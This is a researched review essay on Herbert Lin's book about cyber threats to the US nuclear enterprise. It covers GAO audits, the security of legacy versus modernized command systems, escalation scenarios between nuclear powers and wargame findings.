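# Herbert Lin's "Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons" and its view of risk to nuclear command systems

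## What does Lin's book cover, and where does it find cyber risk?

Herbert Lin's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* is about how dependence on computers could make US nuclear weapons fail when a president needs them, or help start a nuclear war. Stanford University Press published it in October 2021, early in a long program to replace most US nuclear forces and the systems that direct them. It covers the whole US nuclear enterprise, meaning everything that builds, maintains, carries, commands and plans the use of nuclear weapons. The part that usually gets the most attention is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links that warn of attack, support a decision and carry orders.

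Lin's book asks how, if at all, growing dependence on information technology could "lead to a nuclear war that no sane person would want", as quoted by Bugos (2022) in *July/August 2022 Books of Note*, a column in the magazine Arms Control Today. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), an article drawn from the book and published that June in the Texas National Security Review, also asks whether computers could make nuclear deterrence fail. A weapon that does not work when a president orders its use is a different problem from a war that nobody meant to start, and a remedy for one can aggravate the other. Lin says that these risks are "poorly understood" and that parts of the modernization program will probably make them worse.

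The publisher summarizes the seven chapters of Lin's book in *Table of Contents for Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*. Lin first explains how cyber attacks work and says nuclear strategists started to care about them because a Trump administration review had raised the possibility of answering a serious cyber attack with nuclear weapons. He then goes through the nuclear enterprise part by part, draws lessons from security engineering, works through hypothetical crises and ends with advice to the government. He writes little about other nuclear states, but thinks they face many of the same risks, in somewhat different proportions because their forces differ and their technology is generally less sophisticated.

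### Lin, his predecessor and his reviewers

Lin is a physicist by training. His biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), *Herbert Lin*, lists a doctorate from MIT and four years on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee (1986 to 1990). He then spent 24 years directing studies of information technology and public policy at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. He sat on President Obama's cybersecurity commission in 2016. Until 2025 he belonged to the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group that sets the Doomsday Clock.

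Lin's publisher bills the book as the first to consider cyber risk across the entire nuclear enterprise. That is hard to square with the blurb for *Hacking the Bomb*, a 2018 book by the British academic Andrew Futter, which promised the "first ever comprehensive assessment" and a survey "right across the nuclear weapons enterprise". Lin's own claim is more modest. He told the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research center where he holds a fellowship, that he had found "very little treatment" of cyber's effect on all the elements of the enterprise. The two books do differ in coverage, as Lin examines one country in detail. *Hacking Nuclear Weapons*, a 2018 review on the Engineering Ethics Blog, describes Futter as collecting public information on the main nuclear powers, chiefly Russia, China and the United States. Jeffrey Caton reviewed the two books together in Parameters, the quarterly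 of the US Army War College.

The publisher quotes favorable reviews, including one by Ken Roberts for H-War that recommends the book for its account of the digitalization of NC3. Anna Miskelley, in American University's *Book Review*, also presents it as a book about the vulnerabilities of NC3. Both descriptions are narrower than Lin's stated point, which was that the problem extends beyond NC3.

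Miskelley also thinks Lin could have made more of the idea that NC3 needs good security to stay functional, flexible and efficient. She relays critics' objection to his proposal to give up launch on warning, which means launching missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking weapons detonate. The critics say accidental launch is very unlikely, since none of 32 US nuclear weapons accidents led to an accidental detonation or a war. But most of those accidents were aircraft crashes, fires and similar events, so they are weak evidence about how leaders would act on false data from a warning system.

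### Basic terms and two kinds of risk

An attacker can damage three properties of a computer system. Confidentiality means only authorized people can see the information. Integrity means nobody has wrongly altered the data or programs. Availability means the system is there when its users need it. Most of Lin's nuclear examples involve integrity, because people notice a blank screen sooner than a slightly wrong number.

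Penetration means getting in, which requires an access path and a vulnerability. The payload is the code that determines what the intruder does inside, such as copying files, changing them or shutting something down. In his slides *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), from a talk that December, Lin says that spies and saboteurs get in by the same methods, so a victim who discovers an intruder cannot know the intruder's purpose until the payload runs.

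Entanglement is the use of the same systems for nuclear and conventional military tasks. For example, US early-warning satellites detect launches of both intercontinental nuclear missiles and the shorter-range missiles of a conventional war. An enemy who interferes with the satellites to stop them from detecting conventional missiles also weakens US warning of a nuclear attack.

The remaining idea, from nuclear strategy, is that nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use and must never work otherwise. These demands conflict because every added safeguard against misuse is one more thing that can fail in a crisis. Lin observes that the military leans towards "always" and civilians towards "never", and he thinks this gives military operators a reason to weaken safeguards. He gives the example of the Minuteman III missile, whose codes against unauthorized use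 were, according to his slides, all zeros in the mid-1970s.

An attack on "always" could cut communications, alter an order, or slow the procedures for verifying orders. It could also lead a launch crew to question a valid order. An attack on "never" would have to make an improper order look valid, for instance by impersonating the president. Lin expects such attackers to concentrate on tricking the people in the chain of command.

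Lin sorts the risks into two kinds, which do not match the two halves of the rule exactly. The first is a deliberate attack that stops the United States from using nuclear weapons after a proper decision to use them, say in retaliation, which is a failure of "always". The second is escalation by the United States because it misunderstands events. An adversary might break into a US system for a non-nuclear purpose, and Washington might mistake the intrusion for a nuclear move. This is inadvertent escalation, a step towards nuclear use that results from an action not meant to cause it. Somebody might also provoke the United States on purpose, such as terrorists who make their attack look like another country's.

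In both routes to escalation, a mistake or deception leads the president to give a proper order through the proper channels. No one has to break the "never" rule, and safeguards against forged orders don't prevent such an order. Forged orders have no obvious place among Lin's two risks, which fits with how little they worry him.

### Warheads

The United States has made no entirely new nuclear explosive device since the Cold War and stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Department of Energy scientists therefore rely largely on computer simulation to judge whether aging warheads still work, using data from past tests and from current experiments that involve no nuclear explosion. In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, Lin points out that someone who quietly altered the simulation codes or the databases would corrupt the basis for those judgments. Scientists might then lose confidence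 in sound weapons or remain confident in faulty ones. The hardest attacker to stop is an insider with every necessary clearance, a threat that Lin says the laboratories take very seriously.

Warhead fabrication also depends on computer-controlled machines. They shape components, including the high explosives that compress the fissile material, to very tight tolerances. Even machines with no internet connection need programs and data, and tampering with either could produce parts slightly out of specification. Lin plays down this risk because later inspections would probably catch the faults. He is more concerned about the electronics inside the weapon, which time the sequence of events leading to the explosion. A vulnerability could enter them at any point in the supply chain, from the fabrication of a component to final assembly.

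In the SolarWinds breach of December 2020, intruders used compromised commercial software to reach many organizations, including the Department of Energy. The department reported that the malware had stayed on its business networks. Lin generally distrusts such assurances, because security specialists have often found connections between networks whose owners describe them as separate.

A later audit gives some reason to worry about the factories more than Lin does. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) examines the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that makes warheads. GAO found that NNSA had not fully adopted any of six foundational practices for managing cyber risk in its manufacturing equipment and building controls. Three of NNSA's seven site contractors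 did not believe their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' security. NNSA has since carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations, mostly by issuing directives, strategies and plans.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration estimated it might have hundreds of thousands of such manufacturing and control systems and was still at a very early stage of listing them. Officials told GAO that current weapons generally contain little information technology at risk because of their age, but that the newer ones due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. Lin's relative calm about warheads therefore looks right for the weapons now in the stockpile, but less so for the plants and the next generation of weapons.

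### Delivery systems and the 2018 audit

Aircraft, missiles and submarines need computers to navigate, evade detection and release their weapons. Lin's main example is the F-35 fighter, which is due to take over a nuclear role in NATO from older aircraft and needs at least eight million lines of code. A plane might be unable to take off because its computers keep restarting, or might reach its target and be unable to drop its bomb. Lin cites a 2016 press report that the first problem occurred without an attack, in a test where only one of six F-35s could take off. Smaller changes to a program could be harder to spot, and might make a stealth aircraft more visible to radar or a submarine noisier.

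Besides its onboard software, the F-35 depends on a computerized logistics system for repairs, and the Defense Department buys many of its supplies electronically from private firms. Problems with either could leave forces unready. The department also relies on electronic components and software from many suppliers it does not fully control, and any of them could give an attacker a way in. Lin thinks disconnecting a weapon from the network sometimes helps, but an adversary may still get physical access to it.

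Lin relies on GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) for evidence. GAO read reports of security tests that Defense Department teams ran between 2012 and 2017 on selected weapon systems, mostly ones still under development, and interviewed officials from nine programs. Nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities serious enough to endanger their missions. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

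The defenders also did poorly. One test team worked for several weeks without being noticed. Another rebooted a running system, but its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for it. One program had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control again.

These results should be interpreted with some care. Lin's slides list many of them one after another, which makes them sound like a description of the typical weapon. GAO itself printed a test official's objection to the timing figures: a determined adversary can spend months or years on a target, so the difference between a few hours and a few days means little. GAO included the password case only to show how easily the team got in.

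The tests probably understated the danger. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. The testers mainly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and in at least one case they could not test a contractor's proprietary network. Lin encountered similar restrictions at an Army brigade exercise he attended. The opposing force was supposed to be free to invent its own tactics, but the people playing its hackers told him they were highly constrained. Some program officials, however, complained to GAO that testers received information no real adversary would have. The test organizations answered that they needed it to imitate a capable attacker in the little time available.

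The larger limit for Lin's purposes is that GAO examined weapon systems in general. It did not name them, and the category includes radios and combat vehicles as well as aircraft and ships. GAO also warned that each example applied to only one system and that programs might fix flaws before fielding. The audit supports a claim about how the Pentagon develops weapons that depend on software. That claim is relevant to new nuclear bombers and submarines because they come out of the same acquisition system, but it does not establish how vulnerable any particular one is.

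GAO returned to the subject in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) and found more testing than before. But the contracts for three of the five programs it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them. GAO recommended that the services write guidance on putting such requirements into contracts. The Army did so in 2022. The Navy, which buys the missile submarines, told GAO in May 2026 that it expects to finish its guidance by the end of fiscal year 2028.

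### Command, control and communications

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives one estimate that NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Lin divides their work into five functions.

Nuclear planning produces the options a president can choose from, whether prepared in advance or improvised for an unforeseen crisis. It relies on large databases. If an intruder corrupts them slowly, the errors also spread to the backups and may go unnoticed for a long time. The forces could still carry out the resulting plans, but less well than they should.

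Force management keeps the weapons and their supporting systems safe, secure and reliable. Lin's slides list no separate failure for it, but his article describes an accident that suggests what such a failure might look like. In 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for an hour because somebody had installed a circuit card improperly.

Situation monitoring collects information on friendly forces, hostile forces and world events, and it includes the sensors that detect and assess an attack. A failure can produce a false warning or cause a real attack to be missed. The United States has had several false alarms of Soviet attack. Lin says that no hacker caused these or the Wyoming failure, but he cites them to show what a hacker might cause.

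Decision-making may involve consultation among the president, advisers, commanders, allied leaders and possibly the adversary. A leak at this stage can do harm even if nothing else goes wrong, because leaders want to keep their options open and exposure puts pressure on them to act one way or another. Lin also considers errors of judgment, such as mistaking espionage for an attack or accepting false information from social media.

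Force direction turns a decision into orders that the forces can recognize as genuine, including orders to stop. If it fails, the president loses contact with the forces, which is the clearest violation of "always". Lin also includes communication with the enemy's leaders, which accounts of NC3 usually leave out. Without it, a war is hard to end. But the two sides won't have designed their equipment to work together, and a leader who transmits may reveal their location to an enemy who can then target it.

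There is little public evidence on how secure NC3 systems are. Senior commanders have described the present cyber threat to NC3 as fairly minimal, mainly because the legacy system, built largely from dedicated point-to-point links, connects to so little else. In its *Project Announcement* (2026), the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Defense Department's internal watchdog, said in January that it was starting an audit of cybersecurity in high-risk NC3 systems, which may provide a more direct check.

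### What worries Lin most

In a radio interview about the book, Federal News Network's *The nation's last line of defense is controlled by really, really old technology*, Lin said his main message was that cyber threats reach through the whole nuclear enterprise, "from soup to nuts". He was more worried about delivery systems and, within command and control, the sensitive databases needed to get weapons where they are supposed to go. He was less worried about the reliability of warheads, and not particularly worried that someone would break in and issue a false launch order.

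Lin explains his reasons more clearly in the Hoover Institution interview. A US launch requires human intervention at several points, and he thinks the government has done an admirable job of distinguishing proper orders from improper ones. He rates the security of the Energy Department's computers as "pretty good", though imperfect. Security "isn't so good" for weapon systems, at least according to GAO. His concern about delivery systems therefore relies heavily on a GAO audit that did not identify any nuclear system.

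The worry about databases is based mostly on experience. Lin thinks it highly likely that at least some important databases are kept in unprotected Excel files on somebody's work computer, probably inside a classified network, but that anyone who gets into that network could alter them. This is an informed guess, but what GAO's testers found on other military systems makes it plausible.

In the Federal News Network interview, Lin also discussed the plan to integrate nuclear and conventional forces more closely. He said a command system that serves both has to be more complex than one that serves nuclear forces alone, and that added complexity makes a system harder to secure. He was not sure the benefits were worth the risk.

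## Is the old nuclear command system safer than its replacement?

Lin thinks the old system is safer from hackers than the modernized system will be, at least at first, but he still wants the government to replace it. Hacking is only one way a command system can fail, and the old equipment is wearing out.

### Why the legacy system is hard to hack

The phrase "fairly minimal" comes from General John Hyten, who in 2019 headed US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. At a Senate hearing that February, he said one of the great things about the system "being so old" was how small the cyber threat was (U.S. Strategic Command, 2019). He said his command saw thousands if not millions of attempts to get into its networks every day, including those by people who were merely curious. The nuclear side was much more secure, he said, because much of it was "closed off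 to the world".

Hyten gave two reasons, age and isolation. In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, Lin treats isolation as the main one. The military has added many newer components over 30 years, and the threat has stayed low because engineers connected them to the old point-to-point wiring. An intruder on another network has no route to a line that connects only two sites. If that is right, replacing the wiring will remove the protection, regardless of the age of the equipment at either end. In 2014 Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command was already working to replace hardwired links with a national network based on internet protocols.

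Lin put more weight on the system's age in his Federal News Network interview, where he said a hack written for a modern machine "just wouldn't run" on the old ones. Age is a weaker defense than the wiring. It stops ready-made malware, but a government can write code for the particular computer it wants to disrupt, and Lin warns in his slides that attackers of nuclear forces are likely to be unusually sophisticated and well funded. The defense also weakens each time the military replaces an old component.

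### Isolation does not prevent breakdowns

The 2010 failure in Wyoming, when crews lost contact with 50 missiles, happened on an isolated system. Buried cables connected the missiles, one-ninth of the Minuteman III fleet, to five launch control centers. Burns (2013) reports in *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* that investigators traced the loss of contact with all 50 missiles to a single replacement circuit card that was an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the centers' routine status queries to the missiles had fallen out of step and jammed the system. Crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. According to The Independent, the Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, so the incident falls well short of a failure of "always".

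Spare parts are another problem. Lin told Federal News Network that manufacturers go out of business and the military has to buy parts "on eBay or something like that". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Hyten described NC3 to the House Armed Services Committee as "robust, resilient, and ancient", with some parts dating from the 1960s. He told the senators that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months of command. He was concerned that he couldn't effectively explain why the system worked so well, since its builders had used different pathways and structures 50 years earlier.

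Lin reports Hyten as warning that the system's functionality would be questionable in about a decade, but Hyten said more bluntly that it "won't work after about another decade", which means around 2029. He offered no public evidence for that date, and he was at the hearing partly to defend the modernization budget. He was also poorly placed to predict when the system would stop working, because he could not explain why it works.

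Besides aging parts, changes in military threats are a reason to modernize. Lin notes that space was much more of a sanctuary in the mid-1980s, when NC3 last underwent major change. Point-to-point wiring does not protect satellites from attack. He also notes that potential adversaries now put more emphasis on limited nuclear strikes, which could damage communications in one region while the war continued.

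### How more functions lead to more flaws

Lin argues that commanders, like other users, want a modernized system to do more than the old one. They want it to work faster, offer more options and exchange data with other systems. Security helps them only during an attack and mostly gets in the way the rest of the time. Designers who have to choose between security and new functions therefore usually choose the functions.

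Lin treats it as close to a law that a system with more functions needs a more complex design. The one exception is that better programming tools can, for a while, let designers add functions without adding complexity. Compilers did this by translating readable languages into machine instructions. Unless the tools keep improving, each added function makes the system more complex.

A more complex system has more places for flaws, and the flaws are harder to find because testers have to check more code, interfaces and interactions with other systems. Lin draws on the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said in 1980 that there are two ways to design software: make it so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that no faults are obvious. Lin thinks the second is a bad way to design NC3.

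Lin worries about the plan to integrate nuclear and conventional forces. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control concept would link the sensors and weapons of all the services in one network. Hyten said in 2020 that NC3 would operate in elements of it. Lin expects the added complexity to increase vulnerability at least as much as the new outside connections do.

The schedule adds to the risk. Strategic Command wants an architecture that can change as threats change, but Lin argues that for any given set of functions, the less secure version is always faster and cheaper to build. He doubts that Silicon Valley's rapid development methods would help, because they produce software that works but is not robust or secure.

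This argument is convincing about the direction of the change but does little to establish its size. Lin acknowledged in 2021 that few details of the new architecture were public. The legacy system is also complex. He calls it a patchwork of components and custom-made fixes, and he accepts that a fresh design could tidy it up. Some complexity also adds protection. According to Exchange Monitor's *STRATCOM Seeking Aid From Industry to Protect Next NC3 System*, Hyten wanted a "nearly infinite" number of pathways for messages, so that no enemy could find or block them all. Extra pathways make it harder to cut the president off from the forces, but each one must also be secured.

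Lin still does not recommend keeping the old system. He told Federal News Network that the risk of new bugs "doesn't mean by the way that you should not upgrade", only that the upgrade needs great care.

### How much a clean record proves

Lin also points out that the legacy system "has not failed catastrophically". He does not say over what period, but the last major modernization was around 1985, 36 years before his 2021 article.

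Thirty-six years without a catastrophic failure is only weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. If the chance of such a failure is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through 36 years without one is (1 − p)^36, which drops to 5% when p is about 8%. At 95% confidence, then, the record rules out only yearly risks above about 8%. A system with a yearly risk of 2%, which would be alarming for nuclear weapons, would still have a 48% chance of producing the same record. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1% at the same confidence level would take about 300 years without a failure.

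Even this infers too much from the record, because both the risk and the system have changed over time. The Congressional Research Service notes that the present hardened communications satellites, first launched in 2010, replaced a constellation from the 1980s, and that deployment of the current missile-warning satellites began in 2011. The 36 years also include no war between nuclear powers. Lin told Federal News Network that countries do not use their wartime cyber capabilities in peacetime, so there is no reason to think the United States has seen the worst of them.

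The stronger part of Lin's argument is that operators found and fixed problems over decades of use, and a new system starts without that experience. This is true of software in general and doesn't depend on the arithmetic. But the 2010 Wyoming incident shows that the operators' learning was incomplete. Burns reports that the same fault had occurred in 1998 and that the Air Force never put some of the resulting recommendations into practice. One was to lay a straightedge across the circuit cards to check that they were properly seated, which the investigators thought might have prevented the 2010 failure entirely.

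### Lin's remedies and what they cost

Lin would start by deciding which functions nuclear operations cannot do without. These would be roughly what the military calls the "thin line", the part of NC3 that keeps the president connected to senior commanders and the forces under all conditions. Bombers might then lose the ability to report bomb damage or to receive new targets on the way to their first ones. Designers would keep the sensors that stop a warhead from exploding before it has gone through the physical conditions of a real delivery, even though they add complexity. They would build this core first and add to it later. Commanders would have to give up things they want, in what Lin expects to be dozens if not hundreds of separate decisions.

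The same core could also run on an entirely independent backup, in case an attacker compromises the main system. Borghard, writing for the Atlantic Council, similarly proposed to the Biden administration a review of where the military should require analog or other redundant systems. A backup costs money to build and maintain, and keeping it independent would be hard. If it shares suppliers, software or databases with the main system, one attack could affect both.

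A more modest idea is manual fallback, in which people keep the ability to do a minimum set of tasks themselves, such as planning the midair refueling of bombers, so that they can sanity-check the computers' output and take over if necessary. Designers have to provide for this from the start, and crews have to keep practicing skills they seldom need. Lin also wants all operators to act as if an adversary were already inside their networks, though he admits this would be inconvenient and reduce productivity.

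Lin wants frequent red-teaming to find out whether any of this is happening. In red-teaming, friendly testers attack a system as a capable enemy would. The constraints on testers in GAO's 2018 audit show why he insists on realism. One reason the military limits realistic tests is that they can disrupt working systems. Lin also wants the results to go to the officials who oversee programs, because program managers have reasons to neglect bad news.

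Lin's last remedy is to let Strategic Command allocate funds for NC3 itself. Strategic Command operates the system, but the Air Force, Navy and other services buy most of it, and they care mostly about conventional war. As long as they control the money, Lin expects them to settle many small design questions in their own favor. They have good reason to resist the change, because they would lose some control over equipment that they also need for conventional operations.

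### What running both systems would miss

Lin also wants the old and new systems to run side by side for an extended period, with operators checking the new system's outputs against the old one's. In his slides, he says this should continue until the new system has a proven track record. He concedes that it would be expensive and difficult.

Ten years without a catastrophe would prove very little, since by the same calculation as before they would rule out only yearly risks above about 26%. Engineers would learn more from minor disagreements between the two systems, because each one points to a fault somewhere that they can look for.

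Some faults would not cause the old and new systems to produce different results. If both use the same corrupted database or faulty sensor, they will produce the same wrong answer. Malicious code set to activate at a particular moment will also go unnoticed until then. New functions, where Lin expects much of the added complexity, have no counterpart in the legacy system to compare them with.

Nuclear war is the largest gap in a side-by-side comparison of the two systems. Lin notes that nobody has ever tested NC3 from end to end in a real nuclear environment, so years of agreement between the systems in peacetime would not show how either behaves in a nuclear war. The comparison also relies on the old system's isolation, which engineers could weaken by connecting it to the networked system to exchange data. Running both systems would keep the old equipment in service at the age when, if Hyten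 was right, it is least dependable.

### Where modernization stands

The replacement is far from finished. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernizing NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Air Force awarded the contract for a new airborne command center in April 2024. The Navy is developing a successor to the aircraft that relay orders to submarines and is extending the life of the current fleet until fiscal year 2038. In December 2025 the Air Force was only beginning to approach industry about another airborne command post. Much of the old equipment will therefore still be in service well after 2029.

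NC3 modernization is moving in the direction Lin expected. In the NucleCast episode *Inside NC3 Modernization, Securing the Future of Nuclear Command and Control*, Todd Sriver, the director of NC3, discusses the move from 1980s-era technology to a digital "network-of-networks". Vergun (2025), in *War Department Continues Nuclear Modernization*, reports a Strategic Command general as saying that the new NC3 will incorporate cybersecurity and be able to integrate with existing and future systems. It will also include automation and AI to aid operators. These goals are reasonable, and most of them add functions to the system.

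Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon's senior civilian for nuclear deterrence, told Congress that the transition from old to new forces was a "heightened risk period" (*Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*, 2026). He said NC3 modernization aimed to retain redundancy across all mission essential functions, and that the Pentagon must sustain legacy systems until their replacements are ready. This resembles Lin's advice on backups and overlap, but redundancy does not guarantee an independent backup, and the Pentagon could keep the old system until the new one works without comparing their outputs for years. Kadlec's written statement does not mention cyber threats.

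Congress has gone further on oversight than on design. It requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 could withstand cyber attack, and in 2021 it ordered an independent review of nuclear safety and security, known as the Failsafe Review. For fiscal year 2024 it told the Pentagon to develop a cyber defense plan for NC3 based on actual threats. It also put NC3 into a single budget category with its own annual assessment, which makes underfunding easier to trace. Strategic Command still can't allocate the money, however, and the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* describes responsibility for buying NC3 as fragmented. There is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has adopted Lin's minimum core, his side-by-side comparison or his unrestricted red teams, though it may have done some of this in secret. The Inspector General's audit could show whether the measures the Pentagon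 did adopt are working.

### Does AI change the argument?

Lin's argument makes an exception for better programming tools, and AI may be one. The most thorough way to check software is formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property and a computer checks the proof. Writing these proofs by hand is slow and requires specialists. If AI makes this much easier, Lin's claim that complexity hinders checking becomes weaker.

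Attackers can use AI too. A wave of low-effort attacks on internet-connected systems would pose little risk to a dedicated cable, but more to a networked successor if it had outside connections. The old machines may also lose some of the protection they get from being unusual, because AI could make it easier to write code for them.

Even if proofs were easy to produce, they would address only part of the problem Lin describes. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, for example, could remove a whole class of flaws from a component of NC3. It would not show that a satellite's data were correct, that 250 systems would work together under attack, or that the designers had asked for the right behavior. Easier programming also helps developers add the extra functions users ask for, and Lin's argument starts with those requests.

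## Could a cyber intrusion be misread and lead to nuclear escalation?

An intruder could push two countries towards nuclear war without damaging anything. In most of Lin's hypothetical crises, the danger comes from what one government believes about another's activity in its computers, or from its failure to notice that activity. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* describes these crises using two unnamed countries, A and B. In his slides, Lin recasts two of the crises with the United States facing Russia or China.

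### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

In Lin's scenario, the United States finds Russian or Chinese intruders in its NC3 during a crisis or a limited conventional war. The intruders want to make sure that the United States is not preparing to use nuclear weapons, but U.S. officials don't know that. To them, the intruders may be about to cut the president off from the forces, and the worst-case interpretation is that an attack has begun.

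The technical cause of misreading is that spying and attack begin with the same penetration and look alike until the payload runs. Studying the intruder's code is of limited help. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that the analysis takes time and that leaders in a crisis may have to decide sooner. Even if analysts establish that the code can only copy files, the intruder could send more damaging code through the same hole until the defenders find and close it.

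Lin also cites *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020), which examines this problem in a future crisis between the United States and China. A country can build a missile at home, but it has to prepare a serious cyber attack largely inside the enemy's network, often for months or years. An adversary that wants the option in wartime therefore has to break in during peacetime. Defenders search their networks harder once a crisis starts, so they are more likely to find the intruder then, when the discovery is most dangerous. Intruders who start out spying can also decide later to attack. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 did this.

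A government that finds an intruder may or may not respond with violence. Buchanan and Cunningham describe four possibilities. The government might use force because the intrusion itself seems so threatening, which would be inadvertent escalation, or because it also has other reasons to fight. It might instead dismiss the threat as bluster, or take it seriously but still hold back.

To assess this risk, Buchanan and Cunningham examined the official statements, procedures and military organization of the United States and China. US policy recognized that an adversary could mistake spying for attack preparation, although recent changes in US cyber strategy may have increased the risk. Chinese writings recognized that the two are hard to tell apart but did not discuss how this could lead to escalation. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that the risk "cannot be dismissed", but acknowledge that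 their evidence could also support the view that cyber technology adds no such risk.

Acton adds that a government might suspect an attack without finding an intruder. If it believes its enemy is skilled enough to go undetected, it may blame the enemy for an ordinary malfunction. In 2010, a badly installed circuit card caused a loss of contact with 50 missiles in Wyoming. The same failure would have been much more frightening during a confrontation with Russia.

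### Attacks on shared satellites

Lin's second scenario concerns entanglement, in which the same systems support both nuclear and conventional operations. His examples are US early-warning satellites and the military's hardened AEHF communications satellites. In a regional war, Russia or China might attack them to weaken US conventional forces and consider this a normal part of the fighting. US leaders would see that they were losing their warning of a nuclear launch and one of the links that carry the president's orders.

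Lin credits the argument to *Escalation through Entanglement*, a 2018 article by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his 2020 article, Acton explains how the mistake could happen even though the United States does not currently fear losing its whole nuclear force. US missile defenses use early-warning data, so if Washington thought Moscow was interfering with the warning system, it might conclude that Moscow was trying to weaken those defenses before a nuclear strike. US policy at the time explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems. Malware aimed at conventional forces could also spread into nuclear systems by accident.

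The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* presents the risk of escalation as lower. Countries have attacked systems that can serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and no nuclear war followed. Entanglement may even deter attacks by making leaders think such targets are too risky. This argument is fair for weapons such as bombers, because a president who loses some of them can still see and command the rest of the force. That may not be true after the loss of warning satellites.

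### Secret penetrations and announced malware

In Lin's third scenario, country A secretly penetrates country B's nuclear enterprise. A might think B's missiles now have a 40% chance of launching when ordered, while B still thinks the chance is 95%. Neither sees a need to back down, because A has less to fear from B's retaliation and B doesn't know it has become weaker. A could make B more cautious by revealing the penetration, but B would then repair the damage and A would lose its advantage.

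Lin takes this scenario from a chapter by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay in a 2018 book he co-edited. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), they say people routinely exaggerate cyberwar, but they treat a crisis between nuclear powers as an exception, because hacking an opponent's nuclear forces can undermine deterrence. In the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay also emphasizes how hard it is to gain remote access to NC3 and control it secretly. A's confidence may therefore be misplaced. As Acton notes, a country usually can't test a cyber weapon against the real target, so A might take risks while counting on an attack that would not work.

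In the fourth scenario, A has planted malware or flawed hardware in some of B's nuclear delivery systems. During a crisis, A does reveal this, giving B enough clues to find a few examples and saying that there are many more. B then has to work out how much of the claim is boasting.

The examples prove that A could get into those systems, but because A chose them, they give B almost no evidence about the others. B would learn more by inspecting weapons at random. But even if it inspected 20 from a large force, never missed any malware and found none, it could not rule out (at 95% confidence) that about one in seven weapons was infected. Inspections also take weapons out of service during a crisis. Lin does not predict whether B would back down, give local commanders more freedom to launch, or decide to use its weapons while it still could.

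### How often do cyber operations lead to escalation?

Lin's scenarios show how escalation could happen but not how likely it is. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at the Hoover Institution, says in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that too much of the writing on this subject relies on "unfounded hypotheses" about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. Her article is not an attack on Lin, whom she thanks for helping to get it published.

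Schneider points to studies of past cyber incidents, hacking during conventional wars, wargames and surveys, which find little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. Researchers have suggested several reasons, including that the physical effects are usually limited and that people react less emotionally to hacking than to bombs. On the Texas National Security Review podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider said scholars love the idea of inadvertent escalation but that it is "really hard to prove".

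These studies lack evidence from the kind of crisis Lin describes. Buchanan and Cunningham note that there had been no military crisis between great powers in the previous two decades, and that surveys and simulations with US participants cannot easily reproduce one. The Institute for Defense Analyses has criticized a stronger claim, that cyber operations help calm crises, as an extrapolation from research not designed to test it. The studies still give good reason to doubt that hacking usually leads to escalation, but they are weaker evidence about hacking of NC3 in a nuclear crisis.

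### What the nuclear wargames found

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested that situation more directly, using a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, run at 11 locations over two years. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

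The researchers randomly assigned each team an "exploit" (a way to attack the neighbor's NC3), a "vulnerability" (a way for the neighbor to attack the team's NC3), both, or neither. They described each attack as very likely to succeed and able to stop nuclear launches for an unknown length of time. They made the threat extreme so that, if it had no effect, they could rule out a weak threat as the reason.

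| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

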